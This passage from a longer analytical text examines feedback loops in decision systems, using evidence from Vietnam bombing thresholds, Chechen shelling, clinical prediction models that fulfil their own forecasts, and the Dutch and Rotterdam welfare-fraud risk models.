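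The village guerrilla squad is the most informative of these outcomes because its members were local, part-time fighters. If bombing had only drawn Viet Cong troops from elsewhere, there might have been more main-force units nearby, but there would be no reason to expect more local squads. Neighbouring areas didn't become safer either. Where Dell and Querubin found any effect on them, it was usually in the same direction as in the bombed hamlet.

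Comparing the four thresholds provides another check. Hamlets just above the line between A and B had about a 5 percent chance of being hit in a given month, and hamlets just below it had about a 10 percent chance. The chances were 25 and 30 percent at the B–C line, 55 and nearly 75 percent at the D–E line, and about 50 percent on both sides of the C–D line. Security worsened only at the three thresholds where bombing increased. A hidden difference between hamlets on either side of a threshold would be unlikely to produce this pattern, although only 3 percent of the observations were near the D–E line.

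Grievances against the government may explain why people joined the Viet Cong even though it was losing the exchange of fire. The F-105, a common American bomber, dropped half its bombs more than 447 feet from the target, which was accurate enough to hit a village but not to pick out the insurgents in it. Between 1964 and 1968, the research organisation RAND interviewed 2,400 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors. Volunteers were more likely than conscripts to describe grievances against the government. They were also more likely to have been poor, so lost income may have pushed some people into the insurgency as well. Dell and Querubin think grievances mattered more, because the economic effects of bombing were weaker and came later than the effects on security.

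American leaders had expected the opposite. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued that reprisals would deter guerrilla warfare by punishing it more heavily. When heavy firepower didn't end the war as quickly as hoped, military leaders concluded that they hadn't used enough. The air force preferred to measure progress by sorties flown and tonnage dropped, which both rose with every raid, whatever happened in the hamlets. Besides the loop that ran through its effects on the world, bombing also created a second loop, by producing reasons for more bombing.

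### How far the estimate reaches

Comparing hamlets on either side of a threshold measures the effect of bombing only on those that were bombed because of their grade. If planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whether it was an A or a B, so such raids don't affect the estimates. Dell and Querubin consider their results most relevant to air wars that expand faster than the intelligence behind them. This describes much of the bombing in South Vietnam, where more than half of air attacks were not responses to real-time intelligence. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions to allocate a sortie, but the military cut this process down as the number of sorties grew.

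Besides the grade, those planners considered regional goals, the positions of friendly troops and the enemy's movements. A rise from 28 to about 33 percent of months is a large effect for a rounding error, but people still chose the targets, not a computer. They spared hamlets with better grades more often.

Reporting bias is a more serious worry, because the record of strikes and many of the outcomes came from the same advisers' answers. An adviser might have reported more Viet Cong activity in a bombed hamlet to show that the bombing was necessary. If so, part of the loop came from the reporting, and security fell less than the scores suggest. An adviser who wanted to show that bombing worked would have had an incentive to report less activity.

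Dell and Querubin looked for evidence that didn't come from the American advisers. Military records, which the armed forces kept separately, show that American battalions later operated and attacked more often near the more heavily bombed hamlets, as one would expect if security had declined. In surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people just below the thresholds perceived more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective. South Vietnamese officials kept filling in the questionnaire for another year after the Americans withdrew, and the estimated effect on security did not change detectably. The survey samples were small, but exaggeration by the advisers can't easily explain all of these results.

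Advisers didn't collect answers for hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled, which made up about 3 percent of the monthly observations. A hamlet that bombing pushed fully under Viet Cong control, the worst outcome, would therefore have dropped out of the data. This probably makes the estimates of bombing's effect too small.

The same study also compares hamlets on either side of a military boundary to estimate the effect of a different strategy. The Marine Corps commanded the northernmost military region, where it placed small units in villages and supported schools and clinics. The army commanded the region next to it and relied on firepower. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region had fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people in that region had more favourable views of Americans. This evidence is weaker than the rounding test because commanders, rotation schedules and much else could have differed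 at the boundary. Neither comparison shows whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war.

### An earlier study of the same war

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas had already reached a similar conclusion in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), using data on about 10,000 hamlets. They checked whether aircraft had bombed within two kilometres of each hamlet in September 1969, then compared who controlled the hamlet in July and in December. Among hamlets under moderate insurgent control in July, 50 percent of the unbombed ones had moved towards the government by December, compared with 39 percent of the bombed ones. Among hamlets fully under insurgent control in July, 51 percent of the unbombed ones were still fully under insurgent control in December, compared with 74 percent of the bombed ones.

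Aircraft may have bombed places where the insurgents were already gaining. To account for this, Kocher and colleagues used insurgent control in July and August to predict September's bombing, then related the predicted bombing to control in December. This works only if earlier control is linked to later control solely through the bombing and through control in September, which they held constant. Dell and Querubin doubt this assumption. The results are another reason for doubt, because in one version being bombed at all moves a hamlet 9.2 steps towards the insurgents on a scale only four steps long. An effect that size is impossible, so the estimate probably counts some of the insurgents' existing strength as an effect of the bombs.

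Their other method, which pairs bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, gives believable numbers. Among hamlets that the insurgents fully controlled in July, bombing raised the chance of full insurgent control in December by 13 percentage points. Pairing can't remove unmeasured differences between hamlets, so the study supports the direction of Dell and Querubin's result more than its size.

In late 1969, before planners had the new scores, aircraft bombed fully insurgent-controlled hamlets about ten times as often as fully government-controlled ones. If the bombing also strengthened the insurgents, human judgement was already sustaining a loop without the computer's grades. The rounding rule made the loop measurable, but abolishing the score would not necessarily have ended it.

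### Chechnya and the opposite result

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) found that Russian shelling of Chechen villages reduced insurgent attacks. The study covers 159 artillery strikes from two bases between 2000 and 2005. Gunners at one base followed a doctrine of firing at random times, without evidence of enemy movement. At the other, most of the shelling was accidental or done by drunken soldiers. Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that was not shelled and counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after.

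| | Attacks before | Attacks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Villages not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The two changes differ by 0.51 attacks, or 24 percent of the earlier level in the shelled villages. Lyall suggests that shelling can turn residents against insurgents who fail to protect them.

Kocher and colleagues propose that the choice of outcome may explain the disagreement. A place may have few attacks because the government controls it, or because the insurgents do and have no need to fight. This is a fair criticism of attack counts, but it explains little of the disagreement, because Dell and Querubin measured both attacks and insurgent presence in Vietnam and both rose, although the increase in attacks narrowly misses statistical significance. Lyall's short window doesn't explain the disagreement either, because security in Vietnam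 fell within a single quarter.

The insurgents' organisation is a more likely explanation. Chechen groups were small and based in particular villages, so neighbours may have been able to put pressure on them. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, which made them much harder for a village to push out.

Attacks might also have moved elsewhere or come later. Lyall thinks displacement was limited, because rebels rarely fought far from home and couldn't predict which villages the Russians would shell next. Souleimanov and Siroky, in *Random or Retributive?*, object that a local, short-term fall in attacks doesn't show that indiscriminate violence works, and that earlier research paid too little attention to where and when rebels respond.

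Lyall's result covers only one link of a loop, the effect of shelling on later attacks. Random fire makes the comparison credible, but it also means that the number of attacks on a village didn't determine how heavily the gunners shelled it. If they had targeted the villages with the most attacks, Lyall's estimate implies that each round of shelling would have reduced attacks and so weakened the reason for the next round. The same targeting rule could therefore be self-reinforcing in one war and self-limiting in another, depending on how people respond.

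### Civilian casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq

Researchers have also studied how people in more recent wars respond when one side harms civilians. According to Dell and Querubin, Condra and colleagues (2010) found that civilian casualties caused by counterinsurgent forces in Afghanistan were followed by more insurgent violence over the next six weeks to six months. They found no such pattern in Iraq. Condra and Shapiro later found that insurgent violence in Iraq rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them. The result for Iraq therefore depends on the analysis, and the evidence from both countries is less secure than a comparison of hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold.

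Harm to civilians could affect later violence by changing what residents tell an army that needs them to point out insurgents. Wright, Condra and colleagues used declassified military records in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing* to show that Afghans gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents had harmed civilians, so such harm can backfire on insurgents too. If people likewise stop talking to an army that bombs them, it will choose its next targets using worse information and probably hit more civilians.

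But civilians may not respond in the same way to harm from each side. In a survey experiment in Afghanistan that Dell and Querubin cite, harm by American-backed forces increased support for the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not produce a matching increase in support for the government. People may inform on whoever hurt them without coming to support the other side.

It is harder to tell whether drone strikes lead to more attacks. *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Shapiro, 2014) pointed out that debates about drone strikes often rest on untested claims about how civilians will react. Dell and Querubin cite data suggesting that civilians made up a quarter of those killed by American drones in Pakistan since 2004. That figure shows that precise weapons still kill bystanders, but a casualty count can't show whether the deaths led to more attacks. The Vietnam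 estimates don't settle the question either, because the rounding test leaves out attacks like a drone strike on a named person based on detailed intelligence.

### Using thresholds to test other systems

Many systems turn a detailed score into a few grades, and each boundary between grades allows the same kind of comparison. Dell and Querubin mention a 2011 study by Luca that used the rounding of ratings on the review site Yelp. Two restaurants with nearly the same average can have different ratings after rounding. If the one with the higher rounded rating then gets more customers, the rounding is the likely cause. To test for a loop, a researcher would also have to track the restaurants' later reviews.

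The inspection office could measure its own gain this way. Suppose it gives every building a risk score from 0 to 100 and makes two visits a year to buildings that score 60 or more, and one visit to the rest. Buildings at 59.9 and 60.1 should be alike, except that the second group gets one more visit. If the next year's scores lead to an average of 1.6 visits for buildings that had been just above the line and 1.5 for those that had been just below, one extra visit this year caused 0.1 extra visits next year, so the gain is 0.1. If both groups average 1.55 visits, the office has found no loop near that threshold.

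The comparison is invalid if inspectors can push a building's score across 60, or if something else also changes at 60, such as the owner's insurance premium. Even a valid comparison would not show whether the extra visit made the buildings worse or only added violations to their files. For that, the office would need a measure that its inspectors don't produce, as Dell and Querubin had in the Vietnamese opinion surveys. The result would also apply only to buildings that score near 60, and buildings that score 95 might respond differently.

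The office must also keep the unrounded scores, or at least everything it needs to recalculate them. Dell and Querubin could run their test decades later only because two sets of records had survived. The probability tables were among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington. The advisers' answers were on computer tapes that would probably have been destroyed if they had not been subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM.

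## What ordinary records can and cannot reveal

Dell and Querubin's test depended on a rounding rule that assigned grades almost at random. Most institutions have only their ordinary logs of what a system received, what it predicted and what happened next. An analyst can sometimes detect a loop from these logs, but usually only by making an assumption that the logs can't confirm.

### What a drift alarm registers

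A drift alarm is software that compares recent data or errors with earlier ones and alerts someone if the difference is larger than chance would explain. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish *covariate shift*, where the mix of cases changes, from *concept shift*, where the same kind of case starts to have different outcomes. Either shift can be caused by the model itself or by something outside it.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts that 20 percent of patients with a certain pattern of blood results will die. A year after staff start using it, only 12 percent die, which sets off the alarm. The cause might be a better antibiotic, a mild winter, or doctors treating these patients early because of the model's predictions. Checkerboard detection could separate these causes, but it requires scheduled reversals, which a log of past decisions doesn't contain.

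The usual response is to retrain on recent data, which makes sense if the antibiotic was the cause. But if the warnings saved the patients, the retrained model will rate similar patients as fairly safe, and doctors who trust it may no longer treat them early. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) compare this to a population where vaccination has made flu so rare that vaccination looks unnecessary in a new risk assessment.

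A detector can also miss a feedback loop. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that trains a model on earlier cases, tests it on later ones, and checks whether the errors are larger than when the cases are shuffled. The paper points out that such methods work poorly for feedback loops, because the changes a model causes tend to agree with its predictions. When they do, the errors may shrink.

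### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

Liley and colleagues worked out what happens when a hospital keeps replacing its model with one trained on the latest data. Suppose a patient's risk of death is 40 percent without extra care, and each point of predicted risk prompts enough extra care to lower the real risk by half a point. The first model predicts 40 percent. Doctors respond with extra care, 20 percent of such patients die, and the second model predicts 20 percent. Doctors then provide less extra care, 30 percent die, and the third model predicts 30 percent. Later predictions are 25 and 27.5 percent, and they eventually settle near 26.7. If each predicted point lowered the real risk by a full point, the predictions would alternate between 40 percent and zero without settling.

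The 26.7 percent prediction is accurate, but it is the risk *after* the care that the prediction prompts. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs the risk without it, which is 40 percent and no longer appears in the recent records. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting models can lead to worse observed performance once people act on the scores, so a hospital that judges by its own records might reject an improvement.

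Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining using the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In the mildest version, they assumed that a model's warnings saved 5 percent of the intensive-care patients whose deaths it had correctly predicted. They changed those deaths to survivals in the records and retrained the model.

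After one retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. With the threshold set to flag 90 percent of the patients who died, false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors.

Saving one flagged patient in twenty probably explains only part of this surprisingly large effect. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1 percent of the patients correctly rated as safe. If one patient in ten dies, the warnings would save about 4.5 patients per 1,000, while about 4 would die from neglect. Deaths among patients who look safe are especially hard to catch without raising more false alarms.

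The first retraining was also worse than the average. Over all the retrainings, specificity, the share of survivors who don't trigger an alarm, fell from 0.60 to 0.48. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which covers the study's published version, reports that specificity fell by 9 to 39 percent after one retraining. Vaid and colleagues tried marking the patients whose care the model had changed, or leaving them out, but neither fully restored specificity. A hospital can try these remedies only if it records when staff act on a prediction.

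### When withheld treatment confirms the forecast

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines how self-fulfilling forecasts limit what doctors can learn when they withdraw life support from comatose patients. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that such a patient might have died anyway, in which case the forecast changed only how they died. The patient's file looks the same whether or not they would have survived on life support.

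Adam and colleagues simulated a version of this loop with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, they changed that patient's recorded outcome to death, then retrained the model on the altered records. They tested each new model on separate patients with unaltered records. The false alarm rate started at 20 percent and kept rising, but the AUC stayed about the same. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so if every patient's predicted risk rises and their order stays the same, AUC doesn't change even though more survivors cross the threshold.

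This simulation is a deliberate worst case, because every false alarm in it kills the patient. The false alarm rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes ignored the model, and it rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch of data.

Adam and colleagues also propose testing whether the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted rises after deployment, which would be a possible sign of the loop. In their simulations, where nothing else was changing, the test needed between 20 and 440 new cases to detect the loop. In a real hospital, an influx of patients who were easier to diagnose could also raise that share.

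A model can even do harm without making a false prediction. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, but radiotherapy helps them more. Some invented survival rates show the result:

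| Tumour growth | Six-month survival when everyone is treated | Six-month survival under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 60% (treated) |
| Fast | 40% | 20% (untreated) |

If the two groups are the same size, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The rule has halved survival among patients with fast-growing tumours, and the model now appears better at telling the groups apart.

A falling AUC isn't always a bad sign either. For a model with one yes-or-no feature, replacing a policy of treating everyone or nobody, van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what each change means:

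| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

An analyst therefore can't interpret the change without knowing how the hospital treated patients before it had the model.

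A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that 20 percent of the patients it gives a 20 percent risk of death do die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding treatment. If its scores had changed the treatment and the treatment had changed survival, the same scores could not have been right both times. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal the harm, because the model predicts 40 percent survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent of those patients survive. But if the hospital retrains the model, it will predict 20 percent and pass the next check.

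In 2025, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* extended the concern to other treatments. It described a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. If the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients in this group, they stop receiving ECMO, and nobody notices if better machines would now save them. The studies by Vaid, Adam and their colleagues used simulation to alter real records. None of this work measures how strong these loops are in a working hospital.

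### When logs contain enough information

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when an analyst can recover the effect of predictions from records alone. Suppose a lender's score rises by 10 points for each missed payment on file, and a higher score means a higher interest rate. In the records, each additional missed payment is associated with a default rate 12 percentage points higher. The same records could arise if missed payments accounted for all 12 percentage points, or if they accounted for 7 and the higher interest rate added the other 5, half a percentage point for each point of score.

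Both explanations fit every record perfectly, but they predict different results for a new model that adds 20 points per missed payment. The default rate would still rise by 12 points per missed payment under the first, but by 17 under the second. The old records can't show which is right, because everyone with one missed payment received the same score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that when the recorded features fully determine a model's predictions, more data of the same kind can't solve this problem. The analyst needs some other way to separate the prediction's effect from the features' effect.

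Randomness is the most reliable way to break it, and it need not come from a planned test. Noise the lender added to its scores for privacy would also work, within the range the noise covered.

Ordinary records can also separate the score's effect from that of its inputs if the model is more complex than the process it predicts. Suppose people with no, one and two missed payments have scores of 0, 10 and 40, and default rates 0, 12 and 34 percentage points above the base rate. The second missed payment raises the default rate by 10 points more than the first does (22 against 12), and the score by 20 more (30 against 10). If each missed payment itself adds the same amount to the default rate, the extra 10 points must come from the score, so each point of score adds half a percentage point. But a second missed payment may simply be a worse sign than the first, in which case the analyst would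 attribute to the score an increase it didn't cause.

A cutoff also lets the analyst separate a prediction's effect from the effect of the inputs behind it, as the rounding thresholds did in Vietnam. To apply the result to people far from the cutoff, the analyst must assume the prediction affects everyone equally.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census income data with simulated effects and 200,000 training records. When the old predictions came from a simple model of the features, adding them as an input made a new model's forecasts worse. A small amount of noise, a more complex model or rounded predictions each fixed this. The method assumes that predictions don't change who applies and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome.

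All three approaches require the lender to have logged its predictions. Suppose it didn't, and a one-point change in a prediction changes the outcome by half a point. If a new model's predictions typically differ from the old model's by 4 points, forecasts learned from the old records will be off by about 2 points from this effect alone.

### Separating taste from recommendation

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to recover users' own tastes from a single table of ratings, with no dates and no record of what the site recommended. They acknowledge that this is impossible without strong assumptions, since any rating could reflect either taste or a recommendation.

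The method assumes that the recommender suggests items similar to those a user already rates highly, and that users accept suggestions with a constant probability. It also assumes that recommendations barely change each user's average rating or the overall size of each item's ratings, and that their influence weakens at a fixed rate with each pass round the loop. The influence must be weak enough for its total to stay finite, which rules out a runaway loop from the start.

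The method breaks the table into patterns, such as a tendency for people who like one horror film to like others, and measures the strength of each. If *t* is a pattern's true strength and α is the strength of the recommender's influence, then

observed strength = *t* / (1 − α*t*²)

Solving for *t* removes the assumed feedback. With α = 1, which Sinha and colleagues used for all their real data, an observed strength of 0.1 barely changes, 1 falls to 0.62, and 10 falls to 0.95. So the method attributes most of any very strong pattern to a recommender, even on a site that has no recommender.

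A second step looks for ratings that the correction changed in an unusual way. It marked these shares as influenced:

| Ratings | Feedback on the site | Share marked |
|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes, two datasets | None | 4% and 5% |
| MusicLab songs, download counts hidden | None from counts | 11% |
| MusicLab songs, download counts displayed | Users saw what was popular | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
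| MovieLens, three datasets | Recommender | 28%, 30% and 38% |

The ranking is encouraging, but these sites also differ in size and in what people rate. The MusicLab comparison is the fairest because both groups rated 48 songs, and the difference between them is only 4 percentage points. The method also marked 11 percent of ratings when users couldn't see the counts, so a similar score elsewhere would not be evidence of a loop.

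Indian films on Netflix tended to have high scores. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because immigrants used the recommender to find films from home, but people who already loved Indian films could have produced the same pattern by searching for them. The method may help researchers choose which items to test in an experiment, but it can't replace the experiment.

### Outcomes that the system's actions don't affect

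Without an experiment, the strongest check is an outcome measure that the system's actions don't affect. To detect a loop through the records, an institution needs data that someone else collects. For example, the inspection office could count stairwell injuries treated at local hospitals. If recorded violations in East rise by half while injuries stay level, the extra inspections are a likely explanation. Police could use emergency calls in the same way if patrols don't change who calls.

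If the system changes the world as well, the institution needs a comparison outcome that has the same outside causes but that the system can't influence. Suppose that in the hospital where deaths fell from 20 to 12 percent, deaths from another illness that the model gives no warnings about fell by one-fifth, from 15 to 12 percent. If outside causes reduced both death rates by the same proportion, the 20 percent rate would have fallen to 16 percent without the model, so the warnings account for the other 4 points. The hospital would then have a reason not to let a retrained model rate these patients as safe.

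This calculation fails if the outside causes differ between the groups, for example if a new antibiotic helps only the first. It also fails if the system affects the comparison group indirectly. Nurses who spend more time with flagged patients may have less time for everyone else, which would raise deaths in the comparison group and make the warnings seem more effective than they are.

Such links can be easy to overlook. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicted kidney injury, then trained another model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the death model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When the kidney model's warnings prevented half of the injuries it had correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the data, and the death model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Deaths would therefore have been a poor independent check on the kidney model.

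Records from before deployment are free of the model's influence, but they go out of date. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, a model trained only on the two oldest years did better than one that kept learning from altered records, but worse than one that kept learning from unaltered ones. Independent measures can also capture too few events to be informative. If East normally has ten stairwell injuries a year, a rise to 15 could easily be chance.

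Even plentiful, accurate records can't show what would have happened if a different decision had been made. If doctors withdraw life support from every coma patient for whom a hospital's model forecasts a poor outcome, the coroner's count of deaths will match the forecast every time, even though the coroner counts them independently of the model.

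## Public inquiries into automated welfare enforcement

A log of decisions also leaves out the reasons for them. Official investigators can often recover those reasons, because they can make ministers and civil servants hand over letters and answer questions. They can therefore trace steps in a loop that no dataset records, such as a decision to keep a programme going because it has found so many errors. Much of this evidence comes from the Netherlands and Australia, where automated checks on welfare payments ended in national scandals.

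### How the Dutch benefits office chose whom to check

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of formal childcare. The benefits office, Toeslagen, was part of the tax administration and paid in advance, before it could check most claims. From 2011 politicians pushed it to focus on fraud. The pressure grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

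In April 2013 the office began using a risk model. Each month, before payment, the model gave each application for childcare or housing benefit a score from 0 to 1, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The average score was 0.05. Between 2014 and 2019, staff checked about 79,000 people the model had selected, roughly 1,100 a month.

The results of those checks went back into the model. In November 2021 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, told parliament that the first training examples were mostly applications that staff had already assessed by hand, and that the office later added applications the model had selected, along with some chosen at random.

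In a second letter that December, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) described another route into the model's training data. The office kept a register of fraud signals, and about half of the people in it were also on a watch list, though nobody could explain why some were and others weren't. For long periods, staff checked every application or change submitted by a person on the watch list, and the staff's conclusions also became training examples. The developers had also used cases from the register's predecessor to build the model in 2013.

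The definition of an incorrect application made this worse. Until October 2019, staff could reject an entire claim because a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. If a parent received €10,000 but had paid only €900 of a required €1,000, the office could demand the whole €10,000 back. The case would presumably train the model in the same way as a claim for a child who did not exist. Staff also wrongly corrected claims when the office had failed to record documents properly.

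The evidence is weaker for two other possible paths:

| Path back to the model | What the government has confirmed |
|---|---|
| Model selects a claim, staff check it, the result becomes an example | Every step |
| Watch list triggers a check, the result becomes an example | Every step |
| Office recovers a benefit, the family owes a debt, its next score rises | Benefit debts were an input, but their effect on the score is unknown |
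| Other fraud teams receive the score and order checks, the results become examples | Other teams received the score |

The first two paths operate through the records, while the third would operate through real debt. The fourth became known only in April 2022, when the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) corrected the December letter, which had denied that one group of fraud investigations used the model. Staff had added the model's scores to files for those investigations and for others into terrorist financing.

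### Why the Dutch loop may have been weak

None of this establishes how strong the loop was. The office skipped applications it had recently checked, so one flag could not lead directly to another. The number of checks also depended on how many staff were free, so the model could change which applications were checked but could not increase the total.

The training examples included checks that found nothing wrong, so a correct application counted as evidence that similar applications were correct, and extra checks on a group could lower its scores. In the urn model of policing, by contrast, a police visit that finds no crime adds no record, so a district can only gain records.

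This may have happened with nationality. At first, the model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Nationality lost its predictive value as the model received more examples of correct applications from these applicants. The office removed the input from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019. It attributed the change to clearer guidance, some of it in other languages. Applicants may have made fewer mistakes, or the model may have been correcting an early overestimate.

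The correction took years and was incomplete. People who were single, on low incomes or without Dutch nationality were still over-represented among those whom staff checked from 2014 to 2019. The system also used the age of a person's citizen number, which was meant to measure how long they had been in the country. Because staff mostly checked the highest-scoring members of any group, the errors they found would overstate the group's overall error rate unless the randomly selected cases offset this bias.

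Staff did not see the score or the reason for a selection, so a high score could not directly bias their judgement. A December 2024 study by the benefits office, available on the Dutch senate's website (Eerste Kamer, 2024), found no sign that staff treated applicants selected by the score more harshly than those selected in other ways. Staff marked the score-selected applicants for "deviating treatment" more often, but this seldom led to a further check. The study is reassuring about one link in the loop, although the office was judging its own staff. Even equal treatment could fill the training data with trivial errors if the rule itself was harsh.

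It is probably too late to measure the whole loop. A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, could not reconstruct how the model worked because the model, its inputs and the results of its runs were missing. In DG Toeslagen's *Openstaande toezeggingen n.a.v. plenair debat PEFD op 15/01* (January 2025), two ministers told parliament that they very much doubted another investigation would find anything new.

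### Six and a half years of warnings

The model ran from April 2013 to November 2019. During that time, several people raised concerns about it or about the harsh enforcement around it.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The deputy national ombudsman questions the nationality input | After an explanation from the office, the deputy accepts that the rules don't discriminate by design but says they could in practice |
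| 2016 | A childminding agency finds that the tax administration lists parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet | The data protection authority receives a complaint and starts asking questions in 2017 |
| July 2017 | The authority asks whether nationality affects who gets checked | The tax administration denies it, and corrects the denial in April 2019 |
| 2017 | The national ombudsman calls the office's approach disproportionately harsh | The strict rule stays until October 2019 |
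| 2018 | The office begins to review the model's overall output | It completes a review only in late 2019, for an outside committee |

The complaint about the spreadsheet comes from the trade publication Nextens. The denial and its correction come from the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in a July 2020 report. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax administration said this use went back to 2013, but the authority could confirm it only from March 2016 because the office had not documented earlier training.

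The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints, not because anyone had found a feedback loop. Managers made the decision permanent in July 2020, after concluding that the model did not meet European data protection law.

The office says the model was meant to protect families, because catching a mistake before payment would spare them a large bill later. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën admitted that strict enforcement had often produced those large bills. The letter attributed part of the over-representation to demography, since people on low incomes receive the highest benefits, but did not rule out bias.

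The same letter contains the closest thing to evidence of a loop through the justification, in which the model's yield is used to win support for more checks. The office had regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and yield, but had given too little thought to its purpose and overall output. If managers count each recovered benefit as a success, harsh enforcement makes the model look better. But the letter doesn't establish that anyone used the yield in this way.

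The first parliamentary inquiry focused on what ministers and senior officials knew. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), blamed much more than a model. According to Nextens, the committee found that the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax administration had all failed, often under excessive political pressure to fight fraud. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020), the committee's chair said that ministers and senior officials had missed several chances to prevent or repair the harm.

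When the office began designing a replacement in 2020, it decided to use fixed warning signs, such as three changes of rent in quick succession, instead of the old examples of correct and incorrect applications. It also planned to tell applicants why it had selected them. Using fixed signs removes the feedback loop through the training data. However, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, the office had already used source data gathered for the old model to train another one, which predicts repayment problems, and it restarted that model in February 2021.

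### Rotterdam, where the data survived

Rotterdam used a similar model from 2017 to 2021 to look for welfare fraud. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The model ranked about 30,000 recipients using 315 inputs, and the city investigated about the top 1,000 each year. Some investigators visited recipients' homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, draws on source code and a trained model that journalists obtained. The city refused to release the training data, but then sent it by mistake in a web file of charts. The file did not include the outcome of each investigation.

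PS News (2023) reported that Rotterdam had trained its model on 12,707 previous investigations. The city had chosen people for investigation at random, by theme (for example, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood) or with the model. It retrained the model every year on results from all three methods, so here too the model's past flags became training data.

About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent of a random sample of recipients. A strong loop could produce such a gap, but this one probably came mainly from other sources, such as anonymous tips, themed investigations or how the developers put the data together. The city's evaluation found that the model was 50 percent better than random selection. If this means that its investigations uncovered 1.5 times as many violations, about 32 percent of the people it selected had broken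 a rule. Adding those cases to training data where the rate was already 50 percent would lower the rate.

The ages of the people in the training data are also evidence against a strong loop. Age affected the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. If earlier versions had worked the same way, they would have sent investigators to many young people, whose cases would then have filled the training data. People under 27 made up 6.9 percent of recipients, so a representative training set would have contained about 880 of them, but this one contained 52. Earlier versions may have treated age differently, since only 70 percent of the inputs stayed the same between the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 models. Still, the final model's higher scores for young people seem to come from having too few examples of them, not from cases that earlier versions had flagged.

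Braun and colleagues warn that targeting marginalised groups can reinforce bias in a positive feedback loop, though for Rotterdam this is an inference. They had strong reasons to suspect that the training data was biased, but without the outcomes or a record of who had been chosen at random, they could not test whether the model's selections had made the bias worse. The city could have tested this by training a second model on only the randomly chosen cases and comparing the two models' rankings.

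The code for Rotterdam's welfare model included a test for whether it flagged too many people of a particular age, gender, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. The city changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021. It says it stopped because similar internal assessments had found bias it couldn't remove. PS News points to government-backed auditors, who found that residents had no way of knowing whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data could produce biased results. Both the internal assessments and the auditors' findings may have contributed to the suspension.

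The city also defended the purpose of the checks. People on welfare must report changes in their finances or living situation, and the longer an unreported change goes unnoticed, the more they may have to repay. This is a reasonable argument for checking, but it means the "fraud" the model learned to predict included honest mistakes.

### Robodebt and the savings it was supposed to produce

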